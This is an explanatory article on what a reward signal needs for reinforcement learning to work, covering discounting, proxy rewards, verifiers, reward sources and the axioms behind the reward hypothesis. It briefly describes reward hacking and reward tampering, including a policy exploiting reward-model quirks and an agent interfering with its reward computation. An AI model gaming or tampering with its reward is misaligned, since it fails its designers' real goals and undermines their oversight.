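# What properties a reward signal must have for reinforcement learning to succeed

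## Reward, return and three meanings of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody shows it the right answer. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board games and video games, to control robots and, since about 2019, to adjust large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In each case a designer has to supply the score. A badly chosen score may favour the wrong behaviour, or favour the right behaviour so rarely that the system learns nothing.

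### The loop, the return and the value

The learner, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward along with a new observation. This loop then repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat. The observation is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. Over many attempts it learns that heating a cold room earns more reward, and its behaviour stabilises.

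The policy is the rule that picks the actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to every available action in every situation. "On below 70°F, off otherwise" is a policy, and so is choosing by coin toss. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over a whole attempt, which may mean giving up some reward now for more later. The quantity to maximise is the return:

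G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. It keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it usually favours finishing sooner. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, interprets a discount of 0.9 as a 0.1 chance that the agent leaves the game at each step. Under this interpretation, the agent lasts about ten steps on average.

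An agent starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and can move one cell left or right at a time. Moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other move gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. The direct route takes four moves, with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729. If the agent steps back once along the way, it takes six moves and its return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

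The value of a cell is the return that the agent can expect from that cell onward under some particular policy. Change the policy and the values change, even though the rewards stay put:

| Cell | Value if the agent always moves right | Value if it tosses a coin at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.71 |

The best behaviour depends on the discount as well as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) works through a very similar strip of five states with a goal at one end. With a discount of 0, only the move into the goal has any value, so an agent further back has no reason to prefer either direction. With a discount of 1, an agent in the middle of the strip also has no reason to prefer either direction, because it can always reach the goal later for the same return. With a discount of 0.9, the shortest path has the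 highest return.

Murphy describes several families of methods for getting a learner from the coin toss to the direct route. The most important for language models is the policy gradient. The learner runs its current policy several times and compares the return of each attempt with the average. It then adjusts its parameters slightly to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to how far each return is from the average.

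Suppose two attempts in the corridor return 0.729 and 0.59. Their average is about 0.66, so the direct route gets a push of +0.07 and the detour a push of −0.07. The detour becomes less likely even though it reached the goal and earned a reward. In the simplest version of the method, the negative push applies to all six of its moves, including the five sensible ones, and it takes many attempts to single out the wasted step. Poole and Mackworth call this the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many actions was responsible for a reward that came much later.

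### Rewards, goals and purposes

Suppose cell 5 holds a charging dock, and the designer wants a robot that is ready for work each morning. The reward is the 1 that the robot receives when it enters cell 5. The value of cell 2 is a forecast of the return from there, 0.81 if the robot goes straight to the dock. The goal is for the robot to be at the dock, and the designer's purpose is to have it charged. If someone unplugs the dock overnight, the robot still collects its full reward and reaches its goal, but its battery is flat in the morning.

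A true reward would express exactly what the designer wants, so in this case it would depend on charge and not on position. Designers often cannot write such a reward down or cannot measure what it depends on, so they train on a substitute, called a proxy reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that a true reward function exists and that the aim is to maximise it, but states that the designers have no access to it and must maximise a different function. Chess is an exception, since +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw is very nearly what everyone means by playing well. Lambert writes that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots.

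Language models fit the loop in a slightly odd way. The observation is a prompt, and the usual practice is to treat the model's entire response as one action, which earns one reward at the end with no discounting. Return and reward are then the same number. (Models that use tools over many steps look more like the corridor, with a long run of actions before any reward.)

The reward for a response commonly comes from a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is an automatic check, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or a set of unit tests for a program. If it outputs 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the expected reward is the chance of passing (*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, 2026), so a model that solves a problem three times in ten has an expected reward of 0.3 on it. A reward model is a second neural network, trained on human or AI judgements to score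 any response. It is used where no automatic check exists, such as for judging whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fits a reward model to human judgements and then uses its scores to train the policy.

Designers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives the standard objective as expected reward minus a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That divergence is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. The penalty is usually meant to prevent reward hacking, which is gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the true goal. Many recent projects that train with verifiers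 leave it out. Where the penalty is present, "maximising the reward" describes the training only loosely, because a policy with a slightly lower reward can score higher on the full objective if it stays closer to the starting model.

### What "success" can mean

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. Someone who accepts this can still be disappointed by a particular reward, for quite different reasons. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, includes an exercise about a robot learning to escape a maze. The designer gives it a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. After much training the robot is no better at escaping than when it started, and the reader has to explain why.

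One possible explanation for the lack of improvement is that the undiscounted return is 1 whether the robot escapes after ten steps or ten thousand. A robot that always escapes eventually already gets the highest possible return. The designer wanted it to escape quickly but didn't include speed in the reward, which a reward of −1 per step would correct. A robot that never finds the exit would also show no improvement, because its return is 0 every time. Raising the reward for escaping from 1 to 100 would not help it.

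"Does the reward work?" combines at least three questions: whether maximising the reward amounts to achieving the goal, whether a real learner can improve by following the reward, and whether the trained system pursues the goal where it receives no reward.

A reward can succeed in any one of these three senses and fail in another. Whether the maximum matches the goal depends only on the reward and the environment, so one can settle it without considering a learner, by asking what the best possible policy would do. Whether a learner can improve depends on where it starts, how it explores and how many attempts it can make. The question about situations without reward arises because a trained policy is usually deployed with fixed parameters and no reward, so the reward affects its behavior only through the changes already made to those parameters.

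A chess program that earns reward for every piece it captures should have little trouble improving. Captures occur in almost every game, even when both sides move at random, so some attempts score higher than others and the program can learn from the differences. But *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that such an agent might get better at taking pieces while still losing the game. The agent can learn from this reward, but maximizing it does not achieve the goal. The chapter advises rewarding only the win. A reward should express what the designer wants done, and any knowledge of how to do it belongs elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy.

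Rewarding only the final result can also leave a model with nothing to learn from, even when the reward matches the goal exactly. Suppose a verifier for a hard mathematics problem never makes a mistake, so maximising the reward means solving the problem. If the model solves it once in ten thousand tries and each round of training draws sixteen responses, all sixteen will score 0 more than 99.8 per cent of the time. No response is then better or worse than the average, so the reward does not change the model's parameters. Lambert describes a training method called DAPO that discards such prompts, along with prompts on which every response is right, because neither kind provides a learning signal. With the same problem and verifier, a model that succeeds half the time would have both passes and failures to learn from in nearly every round.

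More frequent rewards help, but they don't guarantee that learning will be easy. Poole and Mackworth describe a small game on a grid of 25 squares, where prizes appear in the corners and monsters damage the agent. The first hit brings no penalty, but another hit while the agent is damaged does. Visiting the repair station removes the damage but gives no reward. The game has only 250 states and prizes appear often, but the agent is told only the number of its current state and the reward it has just received, not that monsters or damage exist. Repairs seem pointless until the agent has learned that being damaged is bad, which it must discover by chance while seeking prizes.

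A reward can pass both of those tests and still leave a system with the wrong behaviour. Suppose that the reward in the corridor is 1 for reaching a working dock, wherever it stands, and that this is exactly what the designer wants. During training the dock always stands in cell 5. The learner improves quickly and eventually takes the direct route every time, for a return of 0.729. The designer then stops training, moves the dock to cell 1 and starts the robot in cell 3. The robot may well walk right, hit the wall and stay there. "Move right" and "go to the dock" earned identical returns throughout training, so the rewards favoured neither.

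This corridor is hypothetical, but it points to a common remedy, varying the training situations without changing the reward. If the dock is equally likely to be at either end and the robot starts in cell 3, going to the dock always returns 0.9, while always moving right returns 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.45. The same reward now distinguishes the two policies. Murphy discusses video games that generate a new level for each attempt, which forces an agent to handle a family of environments instead of overfitting to one.

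A system can also behave well after training on a reward whose maximum nobody would want. Lambert notes that reward models can have numerical quirks, such as higher scores for text that repeats certain rare words. The policy that maximises such a reward writes gibberish. But a short training run, perhaps with a KL penalty, may stop long before the policy finds the quirk, when it has learned only to give clear and relevant answers. Users then get a more helpful model in conversations where no reward is given. With a longer run, the score could have kept rising while the answers got worse.

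## Where rewards come from

People decide what earns a reward in reinforcement learning, although textbook diagrams show reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent. A room at 70°F has that temperature whether or not anyone cares, but a thermostat earns a reward of 1 there only because a programmer wrote that rule. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) concludes that rewards come from humans, using the example of Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The agent collects more reward the longer the pole stays up, and the people who wrote the simulator chose that rule along with the physics.

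In artificial systems, a person nearly always decides what to reward, but a separate mechanism produces each reward. For example, an engineer who connects a charge meter to a robot chooses the standard, and the meter then produces the rewards. Mechanisms differ in the information available to them and in how much each judgement costs.

| Source of the reward | What it can observe | Cost of one judgement |
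|---|---|---|
| Programmed function | Any variable the program can read; in a simulator, possibly everything | Almost nothing to compute, after the designers' work |
| Measured quantity, such as heart rate or exam marks | One consequence of the behaviour | From almost nothing for a sensor reading to months of waiting for an exam |
| Verifier | The output, plus an answer key, tests or formal rules | Usually a little computing, once someone has supplied the key or tests |
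| Human raters | The output, plus what they know or have time to look up | Seconds to hours of a person's time |
| Model of the raters | The data fed into the model | One run of a neural network, after people have judged the training examples |
| Evolution (for animals) | Signals from the body and senses, such as sweetness or pain | A little energy, after many generations of selection |
| The agent's own novelty or prediction error | The agent's observations and its predictions of them | A little extra computing |

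A programmed reward function is easy to run, but designing one can take a lot of work. Even in Go, as Mathewson notes, different rule sets give different winners in rare positions, so DeepMind's researchers trained their Go programs on a particular set of rules that always yields a computable score. For the racing game Gran Turismo, Sony's researchers rewarded progress around the track and penalised leaving it or hitting a wall. Their agent learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned plenty of reward for progress without risking a collision. The researchers discovered that they also needed to reward overtaking only when they watched the agent drive, and they then added that reward.

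An animal's fitness depends on how many of its offspring survive, and that result arrives far too late for the animal to learn from it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes evolved rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, as turning distant evolutionary pressures into immediate ones.

Rewards for novelty need no outside judge at all. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity in the early 1990s. A typical version pays the agent when its predictions turn out wrong, which sends it towards things it has not yet learned. This keeps an agent exploring, but a surprising failure earns as much as a surprising success. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a blog post, argues that surprise is a poor model even of human curiosity, because the night sky is among the most predictable things people see and they have studied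 it for millennia. (The planets, admittedly, were hard to predict for much of that time.)

### Detecting success

A source can only reward differences that reach it. Let w be the outcome of an attempt, O(w) what the source observes of it, and f the rule that turns observations into reward:

reward = f(O(w))

If a success and a failure produce the same observation, any reward function that uses only that observation will give them the same reward. The reward source's observations must therefore differ between the successes and failures that the learner can bring about.

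The charging robot's position sensor, for instance, gives the same reading at a working dock and an unplugged one. A better learning algorithm cannot make up for this, because the reading lacks the information needed to tell the two docks apart.

Error detection doesn't have to be perfect. If a tester misses a certain bug half the time, the buggy program earns 0.5 on average and the correct one earns 1, so training still favours the correct one. But a rater who cannot read code, and judges each program by how confident its explanation sounds, may score the two equally or score the buggy one higher.

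The condition applies to the source, not the agent. A simulator can compute a reward from facts hidden from the agent, such as the true position of an object behind a wall. A source may also have less information than the agent, as when a language model writes an argument about a document that the rater has not read.

Sometimes detection is possible but takes a lot of resources. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines a version of the problem in which the agent doesn't perceive the reward directly and can estimate it only by an experiment, which may be resource-intensive. A designer can reduce the work by judging a random sample of attempts. Checking one attempt in ten, multiplying its reward by ten and giving the rest zero leaves the expected reward unchanged but makes it noisier. If the agent succeeds half the time, the variance of the reward rises from 0.25 to 4.75,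 so the learner needs many more attempts to tell good behaviour from bad.

### Inside or outside the agent

Sutton and Barto know perfectly well that a robot's reward may come from a chip inside the robot. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they count as environment anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily. That includes a robot's motors and sensors, and a person's muscles. The reward computation belongs there too, they argue, because it defines the task. A thermostat that could set its own reward would have no reason to heat the room. (An agent that finds a way to interfere with the computation anyway is engaged in reward tampering.)

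The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of what the agent controls, though the agent may know about things beyond it. It may even know exactly how its reward works and still find the task hard, just as someone can understand how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

An external reward also has the practical benefit of making agents easier to compare. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* includes the reward in what the environment sends to the agent, so specifying an environment is enough to specify a test for any agent. Mathewson points out that if each agent supplied its own reward, there would be no common standard for comparing them.

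The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg thinks placing the source of reward outside the agent is a mistake in the formalism. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* sets out the argument, crediting Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii. Animals have no direct access to the world. When photons reach the eye, the brain constructs colour from the signals that follow. Similarly, nothing outside an animal transmits a reward, so the animal has to infer from its senses whether something good has happened. The reward mechanism should therefore be part of the agent.

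The best reply accepts that an animal's reward is produced inside its body but denies that "agent" means the whole animal. Singh and colleagues call the usual diagram "seriously misleading" as a picture of animals. They redraw it so that the organism contains both a decision-making agent and an internal environment, where a critic computes the reward from sensations. The reward is then inside the animal but outside the part that learns. The definitions in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) work whether the reward function is inside the agent or the reward arrives as a number with each observation.

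The choice of boundary can still matter. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving a pre-processing step from the agent to the environment can change the value functions and theoretical performance guarantees, even though the problem is the same. This is a reason to state the boundary carefully, but it doesn't favour putting the reward on the agent's side. Goldberg's objection is stronger as a criticism of the picture, which makes it easy to forget that something has to work out the reward from incomplete evidence.

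### Two jobs for one number

In the standard set-up, the reward defines the task, so designers use it to measure how well the agent has done. The learning algorithm also uses it to adjust the agent's behaviour. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argues that designers can instead evaluate the agent with one reward and train it with another. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise uses separate symbols for the environment's original reward and the designed one.

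The optimal reward problem is to find the guiding reward that leads to the best results by the designer's own measure:

R* = the R in 𝓡 that maximises E[U(h)], where h is the history produced by an agent that learns from R

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, h is everything that happens during the agent's life, and U(h) is the designer's score for that history. If 𝓡 includes the designer's own reward, the best candidate does at least as well as that reward on average.

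Singh and colleagues, who introduced the idea, used evolutionary fitness as the score. They simulated an animal on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. Eating relieves the animal's hunger for one step and adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Each animal lives for 75,000 steps and has to learn where everything is.

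The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The obvious choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal is hungry almost all the time, so the important number is the 0.04 difference in the top row, which is a small penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only function included such a penalty. Some reward functions made water so attractive that the animals stayed hydrated but ate too little.

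A perfect learner would not need the penalty, because it would work out that water makes eating possible and drink for that reason. This animal has to discover the connection by trial and error, and the penalty gives it an immediate reason to drink.

The best guiding reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In one of Sorg's experiments, a fish was worth 1 to the designer and a worm 0.04, but the agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to catch fish using worms as bait. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward was positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish, because an agent that learned to fish would have had too little time left to benefit. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms.

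In another experiment by Sorg, an agent can see a worm only when it reaches the worm's location, and it plans as if its latest observation contained all the relevant information. Each time it eats, a new worm appears somewhere else. With the designer's reward for eating, the agent averaged 0.0000086 worms per step because it tended to keep returning to the same place. Moving at random would have averaged 0.0060. Adding a large reward for actions it had not tried recently raised the agent's average to 0.0745. An agent with enough memory and computing power to track where the worm might be averaged 0.1153 with the original reward.

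How much a designed reward helps depends on the agent's limitations. Sorg made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. At depth zero, the agent ignored every reward and moved at random. The designed reward helped at intermediate depths. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead already behaved optimally with the designer's own reward.

These results sit awkwardly with Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what one wants done and not how to do it. A thirst penalty is exactly the kind of "how" they warn against. The difference is that Singh and colleagues tested each candidate against fitness, and a chess programmer who rewards captures on a hunch has not tested anything. Such testing is expensive. Running 3,240 candidates for a single lifetime each takes 243 million steps, and this was a toy world. It also requires a designer who can measure the real objective,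 at least during the search. (Shaping, a related technique, adds intermediate rewards under conditions meant to leave the best behaviour unchanged, a restriction that the optimal reward problem does not impose.)

### Rewards for tasks nobody has programmed

Mathewson argues that writing rewards by hand will not scale. For each new task, someone must decide what counts as good, code it, watch what the agent does and revise. That is manageable for games, because people built them and can read their variables, but "we do not program the world". The examples of Go and Gran Turismo are successes, so they show that the work is laborious but not where it becomes impossible. The argument is stronger for a household robot or a chatbot, which may face thousands of different requests in a week.

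A reward can be learned from material people have already produced. Mathewson describes MineDojo, a project that used YouTube videos and their transcripts to train a model that scores how well a 16-frame clip matches a goal written in English. The score then serves as the reward for many tasks. A reward can also come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people often rank the agent's outputs.

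David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Sutton, the textbook's co-author, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an agent trained on human rankings cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They call this kind of reward "human prejudgement" because people judge an action before its consequences are known, as when an expert approves health advice that no one has followed yet. They want rewards based on consequences, such as resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or measured strength for a new material. People can still supply the reward if they report a consequence they experienced, such as how a cake tasted, rather than predict it from the recipe.

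Go provides good evidence that learning from human judgment can limit a program's performance. DeepMind trained one network to predict human experts' moves from nearly 30 million positions, and trained another program, AlphaGo Zero, only on the results of games against itself. The first network was better at predicting expert moves and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. This comparison tested imitation rather than ratings, but ratings have a similar limitation, because a rater who preferred expert-looking moves would have marked down some of AlphaGo Zero's best moves.

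In Go, the result of the game is almost exactly the goal, but health has no such measure. Resting heart rate falls when someone gets fitter, but it also falls when they take beta blockers, and a heart-rate monitor cannot distinguish the two. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that selects and combines measurements according to the user's goal, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This could require much less human judgement than rating every action, but it depends on users noticing that something has gone wrong, and some harms take years to appear.

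The clearest successes outside games have used verifiers to supply the reward. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated another 100 million by interacting with software that checks proofs. At one minute per proof, a person would need more than 800 working years to check that many. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained language models to solve problems by rewarding correct results instead of demonstrating the steps.

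By 2026 the practice had a settled name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and papers such as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* examined details of the training algorithm. Verifiers partly answer Mathewson's worry about scale, because one program can check answers to a huge number of problems. A proof checker works for any theorem written in its language, although somebody still has to write the theorem. Unit tests are less general, since each programming task needs its own.

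Verifiers vary just as much in what they can detect. A proof checker examines every step, but not whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematician meant to ask. Unit tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. An answer key usually checks only the final answer, so a model that reaches the correct answer through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly.

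## Which preferences can be written as a sum of rewards

Some goals might be impossible to express as a sum of rewards, even if the source of reward could observe anything and had unlimited computing power. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, there are no such goals, because maximising expected cumulative reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothesis a precise meaning and proves that a Markov reward (one that depends only on the latest step) can express a goal if and only if the goal meets five conditions.

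### Goals as preferences between lotteries

A history is everything an agent has observed and done, in order. Chance usually plays some part, so a policy produces a probability distribution over histories, called a lottery. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between these lotteries. They count one policy as better than another if its lottery is preferred at every history length from some point onwards.

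This standard requires a reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, not just put the right one at the top. If a designer only wanted the agent to follow one particular policy, with a fixed action for each state, the problem would be trivial. The reward could be +1 when the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. A designer who would accept any of several policies has a harder problem. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) defend the stricter standard on practical grounds. In robotics, for example, learners rarely find the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones they do find.

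### The four classical axioms

The first four conditions come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ~ B means indifference between them, and pA + (1−p)B is a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

Completeness requires that, for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. This allows indifference between A and B, but not having no view. Someone torn between careers in law and music may have no view. If they were indifferent, adding £100 to the lawyer's salary would make them prefer law, so if they are still torn after the raise, they had not ranked the two careers.

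Transitivity requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Suppose the designer of a driverless taxi compares routes on safety, speed and energy use, and prefers whichever route wins on two of the three:

| | Safety | Speed | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Route 2 | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Route 3 | Middle | Worst | Best |

Route 2 beats route 1, route 1 beats route 3, and route 3 beats route 2. No three numbers can be in that order.

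Independence requires that A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p above 0. Mixing the same alternative into both options should not change the choice. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known violation. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Both options in the first pair include an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, and replacing that £1 million with nothing produces the second pair, so independence requires the same choice in both. The first choice implies that 0.11u(£1m) is greater than 0.10u(£5m) + 0.01u(£0), where u is the utility of each prize, and the second implies the opposite.

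Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, then for some probability p the gamble pA + (1−p)C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is arriving on time, B is arriving ten minutes late and C is a fatal crash. Some designers would accept any delay to avoid any added chance of a crash. For them no such p exists, because the gamble is worse than B at every p below 1 and better than B at p = 1. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls this preference "Safety First".

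### A reward that remembers everything

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents it, meaning that better lotteries have higher average utility over their outcomes. The function is not unique, since adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive constant leaves every comparison the same. For this reason, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to represent.

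With a utility for every history, finding a reward is easy. Let h be the history so far and t the next step, and pay the agent the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Each reward is the change in utility at that step. If the utility starts at 0 and goes to 2, 1 and 5 over three steps, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. The intermediate utilities cancel, so the sum of rewards equals the utility of the whole history. The four classical axioms are therefore enough for the reward hypothesis, as long as the reward can depend on the whole history.

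A reward that depends on the whole history may have to be defined for a huge number of histories. With ten possible observations and four actions, there are 40 possible steps and about 10³² possible histories of 20 steps. A short rule may cover all of them, but the four axioms do not guarantee that one exists. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing the reward may require a complete memory of the past, which no bounded agent or observer has.

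### The fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, they add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery A with the step t placed in front of it. For each step there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

The formula looks forbidding because it uses only preferences. In terms of utility it becomes

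u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

For preferences to be written as a sum of rewards, adding the same step to the start of two futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but it must shrink every such difference by the same factor and never reverse which future is preferred.

When γ is 1, the lotteries in the axiom are fair coin tosses. Let A be a week's holiday, B a day trip and t an hour's wait at the station. In the first gamble, heads means the wait followed by the holiday, and tails means the day trip straight away. In the second, heads means the wait followed by the day trip, and tails means the holiday straight away. Both gambles give an even chance of the holiday, the day trip and the wait, and they differ only in which trip the wait delays. A traveller with a discount of 1 is indifferent between the gambles, while one with a discount of 0.9 prefers the second because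 it delays the day trip rather than the holiday.

The preference that a care robot give a patient exactly one pill violates the axiom. Giving a pill is better than waiting, but once the robot has given one, waiting is better than giving another. Giving the first pill reverses the preference, which no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can do.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), each depending only on the step, such that

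u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and u ranks lotteries by their expected utility. One direction of the proof is short. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, let r(t) be the utility of the single step t, and put the empty history in place of B in the fifth axiom. The formula follows at once. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The discount is therefore part of the goal, so the designer cannot choose it for convenience. If one delivery has a utility of 10 and two in a row have a utility of 19, the second delivery adds 9, so the discount after a delivery is 0.9. A discount of 1 at every step gives a plain sum, and a discount of 0 ends the attempt because later rewards don't count.

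### The agent's goals and the designer's

The theorem applies whether the goals are the agent's own or a designer's. If they are the agent's, the agent must be able to compute the reward from what it observes and does. If they are a designer's, the five axioms apply to the designer's observations, which may include more than the agent's, such as a charge meter reading that the robot cannot see.

The designer's observations can also include a record of the past. If the care robot's designer can see whether the patient has already had a pill, giving the first pill and giving a second are different steps, which can earn +1 and −1. The preference that violated the fifth axiom then satisfies it. But the robot needs access to the same record. Otherwise it will receive correct rewards but won't have the information it needs to stop after one pill.

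Recent work explores how much of the past a reward has to track. Abel and Ho cite a 2025 study by Ávila Pires and colleagues on "stock-augmented" decisions, which can handle goals such as keeping a total within a certain range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts with preferences that depend on the full history and gives axioms under which their utility has a step-by-step formula. It then builds on that formula to reduce what must be remembered.

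### Why one fixed discount is too narrow

Most reinforcement learning uses the same discount at every step, which is more restrictive than the theorem requires. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down a level but never climb up. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that change paths.

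No model with three states and a fixed discount can reproduce these utilities, even though they look rational. With a discount of 0.9, the utilities of the high path and the mixed routes imply values of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle path, which are both wrong and in the wrong order.

Pitis derives a discount that depends on the state and action. This discount may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as later rewards shrink in the long run. Pitis also shows that for any such preference, there is a fixed-discount problem whose optimal values match the utilities of the best policy. But the fixed discount leads to errors in the values of other policies, which a learner follows for most of its training.

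Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar formula from a simpler axiom, memorylessness, which requires that the past never change the preference between two futures. Together with the four classical axioms, it gives each step a reward r and a positive multiplier m on everything that follows:

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

The multiplier plays the same role as the discount in the Markov Reward Theorem, except that it can be greater than 1. A plain sum needs every multiplier to be 1, which requires a stronger axiom, additivity.

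Suppose a robot can take a shortcut worth 2 or a harmless road worth 1. The shortcut damages the robot, so that everything afterwards is worth a tenth as much. The robot then does a job well, for 5, or badly, for 4. On either road it prefers to do the job well, as memorylessness requires. But the shortcut and a good job are together worth 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, while the safe road and a bad job are worth 1 + 4 = 5. A plain sum would have to rank the shortcut and a good job higher, because each is worth more than its alternative when considered separately. The designer could get the effect of a multiplier by making the robot's damage part of the state and lowering later rewards accordingly, but only if the source of the rewards can detect the damage.

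### Values that resist ranking

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as the third dogma, though they concede that it hardly deserves the name. They complain that whenever people write down a reward, they adopt the five axioms without noticing. They begin with completeness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang to suggest that there may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. If so, no reward function can represent those values faithfully, because any two numbers can be compared.

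An agent has to do something, so its choosing one option doesn't show that the option was better. If a designer forces a ranking, the agent will apply it everywhere. A designer who reluctantly makes one unit of justice worth three of happiness has approved every trade at that rate, including some that nobody considered. Abel and colleagues recommend knowing what each axiom excludes and being open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't propose abandoning rewards.

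### Risk

Suppose a designer prefers a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second policy has a higher average, 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return will choose it. Economists usually describe such caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows. A designer who maximises the average of this utility satisfies all four classical axioms but can violate the fifth, because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned.

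Skalse and Abate prove that, with the discount fixed at 0.5 or more, if two Markov rewards rank all possible infinite histories in the same order, one return must be a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer therefore cannot make the agent more cautious by changing the returns nonlinearly while keeping the ranking of histories. This rules out the standard exponential, isoelastic and quadratic forms of risk aversion.

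With a discount that varies from step to step, one of these forms is possible after all. Let G be the plain, undiscounted total of rewards that are never negative, and let the designer's utility be 1 − 2⁻ᴳ. Adding a step with reward r in front of a history gives

u(t·h) = (1 − 2⁻ʳ) + 2⁻ʳ u(h)

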